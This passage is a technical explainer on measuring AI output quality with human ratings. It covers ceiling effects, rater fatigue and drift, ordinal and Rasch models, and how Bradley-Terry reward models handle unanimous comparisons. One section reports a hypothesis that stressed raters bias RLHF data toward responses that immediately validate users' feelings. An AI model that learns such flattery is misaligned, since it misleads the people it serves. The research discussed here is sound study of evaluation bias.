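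The last claim depends on where the pass mark is. In the 1 to 5 example, suppose the rater instead passes every output above 3.5. Detecting an improvement in mean quality from 3 to 4 then takes about 23 labels per system, compared with 155 ratings on the original scale. But if the rater passes everything above 0, detecting the same improvement takes more than 6,000 labels, because nearly every output from both systems passes.

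A pass mark works well only for systems near it, so it suits a decision with one clear standard, such as whether an answer is safe to send to a customer. It is a poor way to track a system from its first attempts to excellence unless the developer moves the mark, and it hides how severe a failure is.

AI Evals FAQ suggests measuring gradual progress by splitting the task into several pass/fail checks. Instead of rating accuracy from 1 to 5, an annotator checks whether an answer includes each of five expected facts. This keeps each decision simple and gives a score from 0 to 5. The score still has a ceiling, because an answer with all five facts can't score any higher, so some of the checks should be hard enough that the best current system often fails them.

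### Matching the format to the crowded end

Developers can combine formats. For example, they can use pass/fail labels on all outputs and comparisons only on those that pass.

| Where ratings crowd | Format to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| At the top, and raters can describe what better would look like | More levels with demanding labels, or a higher pass mark | Raters become more generous over time |
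| At the top, and better is hard to describe | Pairwise comparison, or best-worst scaling for short outputs | Close systems need many judgments, and absolute quality is unknown |
| At the top, when choosing between whole systems | Probability that one system is better | The answer doesn't show how much better |
| At the bottom, with failures of different severity | Error counts with severity, or several labels for failures | All outputs without errors tie |
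| At the bottom, with partial progress | Separate pass/fail checks for parts of the task, or a choice between two bad outputs | A "both bad" option that replaces the choice hides the progress |
| At both ends | Comparison plus a question about whether each output is good enough | The standard for "good enough" changes |
| At different ends for different raters | Reference examples and hidden anchors | Raters mark down good outputs that differ from the reference |

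## Rater fatigue and how to limit it

Even a well-designed question loses sensitivity when raters stop putting effort into it. Tired people often settle for a good-enough answer instead of looking for the best one, which researchers call *satisficing*. The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in 1991. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) explains that he linked satisficing to task difficulty and the person's ability and motivation. In the milder form, people consider only part of the relevant information. In the stronger form, they consider none of it and pick whatever looks reasonable, for example by giving the same rating to things that differ.

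An annotator who satisfices might skim two long answers, check none of the facts and give both a 4. Suppose the rater in the 1 to 5 example gives 40% of outputs a 4 without reading them. When mean quality rises from 0 to 1, the mean rating rises by 0.56 instead of 0.93, and an evaluator needs about 34 ratings per system instead of 17 to detect the improvement. Guessing also makes comparisons less sensitive. A system that wins 76% of careful comparisons wins only about 66% if the rater guesses on 40% of them, and the evaluator needs about 80 comparisons instead of 30.

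### Tiredness and drift

Fatigue makes a rater less sensitive to differences between answers. It is distinct from *drift*, in which the rater's standard moves but differences still affect the ratings. For example, a rater who becomes more generous might give a 4 to answers that used to get a 3, and a 5 to those that used to get a 4.

Drift can still cause saturation, as it did when ratings inflated in the freelance market. If the rater in the example lowers every cut point by three units, raising mean quality from 0 to 1 increases the mean rating by only 0.07.

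Both problems can occur in one session. Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, asked four experienced English teachers to score and comment on 28 essays of similar quality in three hours. Two of them scored the essays in reverse order. The last 12 essays the teachers scored got higher marks than the first 16, which suggests drift, and fewer comments, which suggests less effort. Four raters are too few to estimate how large either effect usually is.

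### Evidence on long sessions

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) randomized the order of question blocks in a web survey (*Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*), so the later questions did not differ systematically from the earlier ones. People answered the later questions faster, wrote less and gave more uniform ratings. But a modest cut in length may not help much. Hanson and colleagues found no clear improvement in data quality when they compared a 35-minute version of a questionnaire with a 50-minute one.

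The most direct evidence on fatigue in raters comes from a test of spoken English. In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) had 72 raters score about 14,000 responses on four schedules, which differed in total daily scoring time and in how long raters worked without a break. Because 5,446 of the responses already had a "true" score, the researchers could measure accuracy as well as consistency.

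Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The most accurate and consistent raters worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions. This is a good reason to divide up a working day, but the study compared only four schedules, so it can't show that two hours is the ideal session length.

Evidence over longer periods is more reassuring. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers 1,329 people who scored short written answers in American school tests. As a group, they became neither more nor less accurate over the days they worked, although individual raters' accuracy varied significantly from day to day. Evening raters were slightly less accurate than day raters, even though their shifts were shorter (3.75 hours against 6.5). Raters chose their own shifts, so this difference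 could reflect who prefers to work in the evening. The study measured time in days, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell within a shift.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations by crowd workers, some of whom repeated the same task for months. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's questions and answers.

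These workers could stop whenever they liked, so many may have left before tiredness affected their work. The accuracy measure also had a ceiling. Other workers judged each description only as true or false, so a careful description scored no higher than a barely adequate one. Workers did repeat their own phrases slightly more over time, as the share of two-word sequences in the image descriptions that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4%.

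Asking raters whether they feel tired isn't a reliable way to check whether their work is getting worse. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue*, people took versions of the SAT, an American college admission test, that lasted from 3.5 to 5.5 hours. They felt more tired as time went on, but on average they performed better on the longer versions than on the shortest one. The result shows that people can feel tired and still work well, though test-takers may try harder than paid annotators.

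### A labelling project in which agreement fell

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every label while three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. After some training, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that is 0 for random labelling and 1 for perfect agreement, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Agreement for the whole dataset was 0.76, which by convention counts as excellent, so the overall figure hid the decline.

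The students also gave the same label to longer runs of tweets. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the trend was clear for two of the three students. They worked faster over time, but speed did not predict agreement. Most of the speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and the students spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about. The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labelled a tweet.

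| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues think the students became less engaged. That may be right, but other things changed too. The students finished the early batches close together but spread the last one over weeks, partly because of university tests and deadlines. The later batches therefore combined more accumulated work, longer gaps and more outside pressure, and the table pools all the batches. Each student's standard may also have drifted separately during the longer gaps.

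The 0.98 figure needs particular caution. The students typically took 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, and three people working alone would rarely stay within a minute of each other for hundreds of tweets. The researchers describe the labelling as independent, but the students may have worked side by side and discussed some of the tweets.

Agreement between raters is also a poor measure of fatigue, because three tired students who all chose "neutral" by habit would agree more often. Ling and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing raters' scores with known scores.

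### Errors that raters share

Averaging many labels removes errors that are as likely to go one way as the other. It doesn't remove an error that pushes many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe this with a simple formula:

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Here p₀ is the chance that raters prefer response A to response B under normal conditions, f is the share of labels from raters in an altered state, such as stress, and δ is how much that state changes their chance of preferring A. Suppose p₀ is 50%, 20% of labels come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A. Then 53% of labels favour A, however many raters the developer hires.

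A reward model that fits this preference exactly scores A 0.12 higher than B. With the KL penalty of 0.05 from an earlier example, training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 11. Testing the reward model on more labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same error.

Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also make similar judgments. This similarity makes a shared error harder to detect, though not larger. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The margin of error on a 50–50 preference grows from about 3 percentage points to 14, so a developer could easily miss a shift of 3 points.

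Even random guessing doesn't average out completely. If careful raters choose the better response 80% of the time, and tired raters guess on 30% of pairs, the better response wins only 71% of the time. This shrinks the gap between the two responses' rewards from 1.39 to 0.90. Collecting more labels makes the 71% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it back to 80%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay any advice. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive material. The figures for f and δ are only illustrative.

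The researchers propose an audit that would compare how models respond to prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. A pilot would apply it to three versions of one open model from successive stages of training. The pilot would test whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether the raters' state caused any pattern in the responses. Testing their most direct prediction, that raters prefer validation more as they see more distressing content, requires data that only companies have.

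### Scheduling the work

Two-hour sessions with breaks are a reasonable starting point, based on the results of Ling and colleagues. Sessions may need to be shorter when raters have to fact-check long AI answers. Developers should schedule the breaks instead of leaving them entirely to the raters, because earlier research cited by Hata and colleagues found that people misjudge how much rest they need.

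Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having all annotators finish each batch within a fixed period, such as 48 hours, so that their standards have less time to drift apart. The researchers haven't tested this recommendation. A tight deadline could also make ratings worse, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that time pressure encourages satisficing. The paper recommends realistic time limits and pay that doesn't penalize careful work.

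Stricter acceptance rules may not make raters try harder. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers different acceptance thresholds. Workers above their threshold kept working at their usual quality, and those below it tended to leave. A worker's average quality on the first five tasks predicted their quality on the last 10% with an average error of 3.4%. A short trial is therefore a good way to choose raters, though it can't predict when a good rater will have a bad day.

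Developers should also mix easy and difficult items in random order. If the difficult comparisons all come last, the developer can't tell whether raters missed differences because they were tired or because the differences were subtle. Random order also spreads any drift in the ratings evenly over the systems. But it doesn't restore lost sensitivity, because a tired rater may still give both systems the same mark. None of the studies above tested whether mixing difficulties keeps raters alert.

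### Checking raters during the work

A developer can show a rater a good answer and a poor answer early in a session, then show both again late in the session without saying that they are repeats. If both ratings rise by the same amount, the rater's standard has drifted. If the ratings move closer together, the rater has probably lost sensitivity, unless the good answer was already at the top of the scale.

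*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used hidden repeats in a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers. Two annotators each labeled 80 repeats, and the first kept the same label on 61 and the second on 67. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and those changes showed no clear drift. However, the second annotator called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a later batch, on a different day. Because the label was so rare, the 80 repeats probably included only a handful of relevant cases, too few to show whether the annotator's standard had changed.

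**Planted items.** In the school tests described above, experts had already scored 5% of the answers that raters received, and the raters couldn't tell which. Two people independently scored another 15%. Supervisors used the results to decide whose work to check more closely. For AI feedback, developers can compare raters' accuracy on planted pairs early and late in a session.

Planted items are better at detecting tiredness in a group of raters than in one rater. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 65%, a developer needs about 325 planted pairs early in sessions and 325 late. Thirty raters could reach that total by judging 22 planted pairs each. One rater who judges 100 pairs a day, five of them planted, would need 130 working days to reach it.

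**Run-length alarms.** Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest reviewing an annotator's work when the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8. Some repetition occurs by chance. If items come in random order and label i makes up a share pᵢ of the total, the expected run length is about

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The final labels in the Setswana dataset give an expected run length of about 1.6. With that mix, an attentive annotator's average run length would exceed 1.8 less than 1% of the time in a batch of 500 tweets, but about 15% of the time in a batch of 50. The right threshold also depends on the mix of labels. If 60% of tweets were neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the expected run length would already be 1.85.

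A fixed threshold for the number of identical marks in a row is useless near the ceiling. In the 1 to 5 example, a system with a mean quality of 3 earns a 5 on 93% of its outputs, so even an attentive rater would give the same mark about eight times in a row on average. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use* similarly notes that identical survey answers can be a sign of carelessness but can also be accurate. It is better to compare raters who judged the same items, then give planted pairs to anyone with unusually long runs.

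Developers can also review unusually fast labels, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends. But speed did not predict agreement in the Setswana project, so speed alone is not a reason to discard a label.

### What researchers have not measured

The fatigue studies above used speech, essays, tweets, image descriptions and survey questions. None measured how accurately people choose between two AI responses after one, two or four hours, or whether they declare more ties as they tire. The effect could be larger than in the test of spoken English, because comparing two long answers means remembering both and checking their claims, or smaller, because the rater doesn't have to keep a consistent standard. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that nobody has directly measured how strongly RLHF annotators' judgments are correlated.

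A developer could measure the effects of fatigue by randomly assigning annotators to sessions of different lengths and including pairs of answers with small, known differences throughout. Accuracy on those pairs would show how quickly sensitivity falls. The share of ties would show whether tired annotators stop choosing, and their errors would show whether they all start to favour the same kind of answer, such as the longer one.

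## Correcting ratings that have already hit the end of the scale

A developer who can't collect new ratings can still get more information from the old ones by using statistical models that account for uneven steps between categories and differences in how strict raters are. But these models can't rank outputs that every rater gave the top mark.

### False interactions

Suppose a developer tests a new training method on hard and easy questions. In the 1 to 5 example, mean quality rises by one unit in both groups, from 0 to 1 on the hard questions and from 2 to 3 on the easy ones. But the mean rating rises by 0.93 on the hard questions and by only 0.31 on the easy ones, where it was already 4.62, so the method appears to work three times as well on hard questions. When the size of one effect depends on another factor, statisticians call this an *interaction*. The interaction here is false,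 because quality rose equally in both groups, but with 100 ratings of each version in each group, a standard test would find it statistically significant about 98% of the time.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that treating ordered categories as plain numbers can create false interactions, miss real effects and even reverse the direction of effects. Averaging several ratings does not solve the problem. Liddell and Kruschke also checked every article that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals, and all of the articles that analysed ordered ratings had treated them as plain numbers.

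Differences in spread cause some of these errors. Suppose system A's outputs have a mean quality of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while system B's have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2. B is better on average, but its mean rating is lower (4.44 versus 4.62) because its bad outputs reduce the mean, while its best outputs get the same 5 as merely good ones.

### Estimating the cut points

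An *ordered-category model* assumes that raters divide a continuous range of quality at certain cut points, as the rater in the 1 to 5 example does. The analyst doesn't know the cut points and estimates them from the ratings. If quality follows a normal distribution with mean μ and a standard deviation of 1, then

$$P(\text{rating}=k) = \Phi(\tau_k-\mu) - \Phi(\tau_{k-1}-\mu)$$

where τₖ is the cut point between marks k and k+1. The lowest mark has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, explain how to fit such models with free software, but a rough fit is possible by hand. These are the counts that the training example would produce with 1,000 ratings in each row:

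| Questions and version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, old | 67 | 242 | 382 | 242 | 67 |
| Hard, new | 6 | 61 | 242 | 383 | 308 |
| Easy, old | 0 | 6 | 61 | 242 | 691 |
| Easy, new | 0 | 0 | 6 | 61 | 933 |

For each row, the analyst calculates the share of ratings at or below each mark, then finds the point on a standard normal distribution with that share below it. In the top row, 933 of 1,000 ratings are 4 or lower, so the point for a rating of 4 is 1.50, which has 93.3% of the distribution below it.

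| Questions and version | 1 or lower | 2 or lower | 3 or lower | 4 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, old | −1.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Hard, new | −2.51 | −1.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Easy, old | none | −2.51 | −1.50 | −0.50 |
| Easy, new | none | none | −2.51 | −1.50 |

The top row gives the cut points if we set the old version's mean quality on hard questions to 0. For both easy and hard questions, the new version's number is about 1 lower than the old version's in every column where both have one. The method therefore improved quality by about one unit in both groups, and the false interaction is gone. Software can make these estimates more precisely by finding the values that make the counts most probable.

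The basic model assumes that quality varies equally in every group. System B would violate this assumption, and its numbers would be 0.5 apart instead of 1. An analyst could infer from this spacing that B's outputs vary twice as much as A's, and then use a model that estimates a separate spread for each system.

Real counts rarely fit a single shift so well. Bürkner and Vuorre use a 2006 American survey on whether the government should fund stem-cell research, with four possible answers. By the same hand calculation, religious liberals are more supportive than moderates by 0.08, 0.19 and 0.44 at the three cut points. Some of that variation may be chance, but a single shift describes these differences poorly.

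Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend first checking whether one group is ahead at every cut point. The liberals are ahead at every cut point whatever distribution of opinion we assume, but the size of each gap depends on that distribution. A system that gets more 5s than its rival but also more 1s is not ahead at every cut point, and comparing averages would hide that.

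### Detecting small differences between text generators

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, used human ratings from earlier studies to simulate evaluations of text generators. Each experiment compared two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. The researchers analysed the results with two mixed models, one treating the ratings as plain numbers and the other as ordered categories. Both models allow for generous raters and for texts that tend to get high marks.

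The ordered-category model detected the true difference more often than the standard model in every setting. Its advantage was largest when the difference was small and the ratings varied a lot. With 50 texts, it was about as likely to detect a difference as the standard model was with 100.

The simulation somewhat favors the ordered-category model, because the researchers generated the ratings from a model of the same kind. They also simulated only cases with a real difference, so the results don't show how often each model produces a false positive.

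The choice of model should matter less when few ratings are at the ends of the scale. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), less than 21% of the quality ratings in every condition were a 1 or a 7 on a 1 to 7 scale, and the researchers expected both kinds of model to give similar results. They still ran both, which any evaluator can easily do as a check.

### Scores piled up at a limit

On a slider from 0 to 100, many scores may be exactly 100 while the rest vary continuously. *Censored regression*, also called Tobit regression, treats a score of 100 as meaning "at least 100". Bürkner and Vuorre discuss a similar problem with data on marriages. If a couple is still together after nine years of marriage, a researcher knows only that the marriage will last at least nine years.

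For a score below the limit, the model uses the probability density of that exact score. For a score at the limit, it uses the probability that quality is at or above the limit:

$$P(\text{score}=100) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{100-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose that 31% of a system's scores are 100, and the scores below 100 imply a standard deviation of 10. In a normal distribution, 31% of values lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean, so the estimated mean is 95. If the share of 100s rises to 69% in the next version, the estimated mean becomes 105. The estimated improvement is 10 points, while the average score rises by only 5, from 93 to 98.

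Censored regression is wrong for outputs that really are equal. If raters give 100 to every error-free answer, and the task demands nothing more, there is no quality above 100 to estimate. Censored regression also adds little for 1 to 5 ratings, because an ordered-category model already treats a 5 as anything above the last cut point.

### Strict and lenient raters

If a lenient rater judges one system and a strict rater judges another, the difference in ratings mixes the quality of the systems with the severity of the raters. A *many-facet Rasch model* separates them:

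$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds of getting mark k instead of the one below it. On the right, θ is the output's quality, δ is the criterion's difficulty, ρ is the rater's severity and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching mark k from the mark below.

Suppose two raters give pass/fail marks. On a shared set of outputs, the lenient rater passes 90% and the strict one passes 50%. The lenient rater passes 95% of system A's outputs, and the strict rater passes 70% of system B's. Adding the 40-point gap between the raters to B's 70% would give an impossible 110%. In log-odds, the gap is 2.20 and B's pass rate is 0.85. These add up to about 3.0, which corresponds to a 95% pass rate from the lenient rater. The two systems are therefore about equally good, assuming that outputs within each set are similar in quality.

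This calculation works only because both raters judged a shared set of outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, warn that estimates become unstable when groups of raters score separate sets of outputs. Eckes (2020), in *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, used the most thorough design, in which nine raters and an expert all scored the same 200 people's answers in a German listening test. Eckes set the expert's severity at zero, so each rater's severity showed how far that rater was from the expert's standard.

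Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to OpenAI's data on news summaries, which 15 raters had scored from 1 to 7. Most raters gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence, but three were noticeably less generous. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people.

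Nobody knows whether the corrected ranking is right. The researchers fitted the Rasch model separately for each system because they couldn't estimate a version that included the system as a factor, so the comparison between systems depends on how each fit set its zero point.

Adjusting each rater's scores by a fixed number of points may also be too simple, because a rater's severity can change with the quality of the work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared model judges with trained people on four sets of English essays. On two sets, the judges became harsher relative to people as the essays improved. On the third they showed no such pattern, and on the fourth they became more lenient.

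Estimates can also be precise without agreeing with people. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 summaries by eight people and, separately, by 17 small language models. The estimates from the language models' ratings had a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for those from the people's ratings, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. But the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37, rising to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the expert humans and the larger models.

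### Test information

*Test information* measures how precisely ratings locate quality at each point in the range. In the 1 to 5 example, one rating provides this much information about a system's mean quality:

$$I(\mu) = \sum_k \frac{(dp_k/d\mu)^2}{p_k}$$

Here pₖ is the probability of mark k, and dpₖ/dμ is how fast that probability changes as mean quality rises. With n independent ratings, the standard error of the estimated mean is about 1/√(nI). The information would be 1 if raters could report quality exactly. The table also covers the earlier seven-level scale, which adds cut points at 2.5 and 3.5. The table assumes the analyst already knows the cut points and the spread.

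| Mean quality | Information per rating, five levels | Ratings for a standard error of 0.1 | Information per rating, seven levels | Ratings for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 110 | 0.92 | 109 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 116 | 0.92 | 108 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 156 | 0.92 | 109 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 364 | 0.86 | 116 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 2,000 | 0.64 | 156 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 30,500 | 0.27 | 364 |

An ordered-category model removes the distortion near the ceiling but can't supply the missing information. It needs thousands of ratings to correctly estimate that a system improved by one unit, from 4 to 5.

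When raters score several criteria, the information from each adds up, as long as the criteria measure the same quality and raters judge them independently. A rubric can therefore cover a wide range by combining easy criteria, which tell poor outputs apart, with hard ones, which tell excellent outputs apart. Rasch models and similar methods belong to *item response theory*, a branch of test statistics. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test results the standard methods were designed for.

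### Estimates beyond the last cut point

If every rating of a system is a 5, the top score, a higher estimate of its mean quality always makes the ratings more probable, so the best-fitting estimate is infinite. A Bayesian model avoids this by assuming in advance which levels of quality are plausible, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption. If two systems have the same number of ratings and all are 5s, the model has no basis for ranking them. Modelling each rater's severity doesn't help, because raters who give only 5s all look equally lenient.

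Even when a few ratings are lower, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Here is the estimated improvement under a normal distribution and a logistic one, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. Both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Rise in the share of 5s | Improvement if normal | Improvement if logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 30.9% to 69.1% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 93.3% to 99.4% | 1.00 | 1.34 |

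An analyst who wrongly assumed a logistic distribution would find a false interaction in the opposite direction, with the larger improvement near the ceiling. The lower marks give some evidence about the shape of the lower tail, but when 93% of outputs get a 5, the ratings give none about how quality varies among those outputs.

This uncertainty remains even when one system is ahead at every cut point. System A has a mean quality of 2 and system B has a mean of 2.5, yet A gets at least as many ratings as B at or above each point on the scale. This happens because B's advantage lies entirely above the last cut point, where every response gets the top rating.

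### Bridging an old scale to a harder one

A developer who switches to a harder scale can keep old and new results comparable by having raters score some outputs, called *bridging items*, on both scales. Suppose 69% of these outputs get a 4 or lower on the old scale, which puts that scale's top cut point 0.5 units above the outputs' mean quality. On the new scale, 99.4% get a 4 or lower, which puts the top cut point 2.5 units above the mean. Because the outputs are the same, the new top cut point must be 2 units higher than the old one.

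The bridging items must not all be excellent. If every one got a 5 on the old scale, the developer couldn't tell how far their mean was above the old cut point for a 5. Ideally, the items come from across the range of quality where both scales can tell outputs apart.

A link based on one part of the range may not hold elsewhere. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared how people and nine language models used a ten-question survey on hate speech. They linked the people's scale to the models' scale by assuming that the sentiment question was equally difficult on both. The questions about respect, attacks and insults then had similar spacing on the two scales, but those about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. Bridging items from both the mild and severe ends would reveal such a mismatch.

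Bridging also works when the rater changes and the scale stays the same. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did on a 0-to-1,000 scale. Adjusting each version to match human scores on 100 essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. But the judges still disagreed with people about individual essays. Across all 12 judges, the typical error fell only from 191 points to 160.

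A bridge doesn't separate old outputs that tied at the top, so raters have to judge those again. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) evaluated models for online counselling. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both got a "Good" rating on 73% of their outputs, but a ranking put GPT-4o slightly ahead, with an average rank of 3.21 against 3.46.

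## Training a reward model on one-sided comparisons

Comparisons can saturate even though they have no top mark. If every rater prefers response A to response B, the votes look the same whether A is clearly better or vastly better. A reward model trained on one-sided comparisons can learn which response is better without learning by how much.

### How much each pair counts

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The slope of σ(Δ) is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), so the chain rule gives

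$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\bigl[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\bigr] = -\frac{\sigma(\Delta)\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))}{\sigma(\Delta)} = -(1-\sigma(\Delta))$$

Training pushes the two scores apart with a weight of 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other's and σ(Δ) is the predicted chance of the recorded preference. The weight is 0.88 when the preferred response is 2 points behind and 0.5 when the scores are equal. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred response is 2 points ahead and 0.007 when it is 5 points ahead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "a form of implicit hard-example mining", because training concentrates on the pairs the model can't yet order.

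*When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that the size of an update also depends on how similar the model's representations of the two responses are. A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation of a response. The update to those weights is proportional to 1 − σ(Δ) multiplied by the difference between the two representations. Two mathematical solutions that differ in one wrong step may have nearly the same representation. Suppose such a pair has a score gap Δ of 0 and its representations differ by 0.1, while another pair has a score gap of 2 and its representations differ by 1. The updates are proportional to 0.05 and 0.12, so the pair that the model can't order has less effect on training than the pair it has already learned.

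Wide gaps are also hard to measure from the votes. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for the sample size needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

| Gap in score | Raters who prefer the better response | Weight in training | Comparisons per pair to tell this gap from one a point wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 66 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 106 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 230 |
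| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 570 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.02 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 4,000 |

Raters choose the better response only 0.4 percentage points more often when the reward gap is 6 than when it is 5. Developers rarely have enough votes to detect this difference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that large preference datasets typically have only one vote per comparison. A reward model therefore has to infer the size of most gaps from other pairs.

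### Why unanimous votes don't fix the size of the gap

Suppose a share p of raters prefer A to B, and Δ is A's score minus B's. Votes for A widen the gap with weight 1 − σ(Δ), and votes for B narrow it with weight σ(Δ). The average push is

$$p\,(1-\sigma(\Delta)) - (1-p)\,\sigma(\Delta) = p-\sigma(\Delta)$$

If 88% of raters prefer response A to response B, a reward model trained on their votes with the Bradley-Terry loss settles at a reward gap of 2. If all of them prefer A, the loss keeps pushing the gap wider. Ten unanimous votes are enough to reject a gap below about 1 at the 5% level, but they set no upper limit, because a wider gap always fits them slightly better.

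Something other than the votes must therefore stop the gap from growing. This can be regularization, a penalty on large values, or the end of training. For a single pair whose gap can move freely, a penalty of (λ/2)Δ² stops the gap where 1 − σ(Δ) = λΔ. The gap is then 1.6 if λ is 0.1, 3.4 if λ is 0.01 and 5.2 if λ is 0.001. With no penalty and a step size of 0.1, the gap reaches 3 after about 220 steps, 5 after about 1,520 and 7 after about 11,000. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every pair, so other comparisons also affect the gap, but a developer can still change its size a lot without changing the data.

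The size of the gap matters when the policy has to weigh risks, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, but not when it only has to pick the better of two responses. Suppose raters unanimously prefer a good outcome to a mediocre one and a mediocre outcome to a catastrophe, and the reward model scores the three at 3, 0 and −3. A gamble with a 90% chance of the good outcome and a 10% chance of the catastrophe has an expected reward of 2.4, so the policy should take it over the certain mediocre outcome. If the catastrophe should have scored −50, the gamble's expected reward would be −2.3 and the policy should turn it down, yet the raters' votes fit both sets of scores. Passing the finished scores through a sigmoid doesn't help, because it shrinks large gaps whether or not they are accurate.

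### Small changes with large effects

Even the order of two responses can be uncertain if raters have compared them only with a much worse one. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, derived how a Bradley-Terry model infers a preference that is missing from its data. If the model knows the chance that A beats C and the chance that C beats B, then

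$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{(1-P(A\succ C))\,(1-P(C\succ B))}{P(A\succ C)\,P(C\succ B)}}$$

The formula multiplies the odds of the two known preferences. Suppose C is a poor answer that beats B only 2% of the time, so its odds of beating B are 1 to 49.

| Chance that A beats C | Odds | Inferred chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 49 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.95 |

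If A and B both beat C almost every time, the preference a reward model infers between A and B depends on how rare the exceptions are. A few careless votes or slightly longer training could change it from a toss-up to near certainty. By the sample-size formula, raters would need to compare A with C about 2,300 times, and B with C as many times, to tell a 98% win rate from a 99% one. If they compared A with B directly, fewer than 70 votes would usually be enough to detect a 67% preference.

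Xu and Kankanhalli checked whether trained language models are this sensitive too. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. In each dataset the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, the second beat the third at a rate the researchers varied from 0 to 100%, and no example compared the first with the third. The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some of the swings happened where the formula predicts little sensitivity. The researchers suspect the model's existing biases and difficulties in training caused these.

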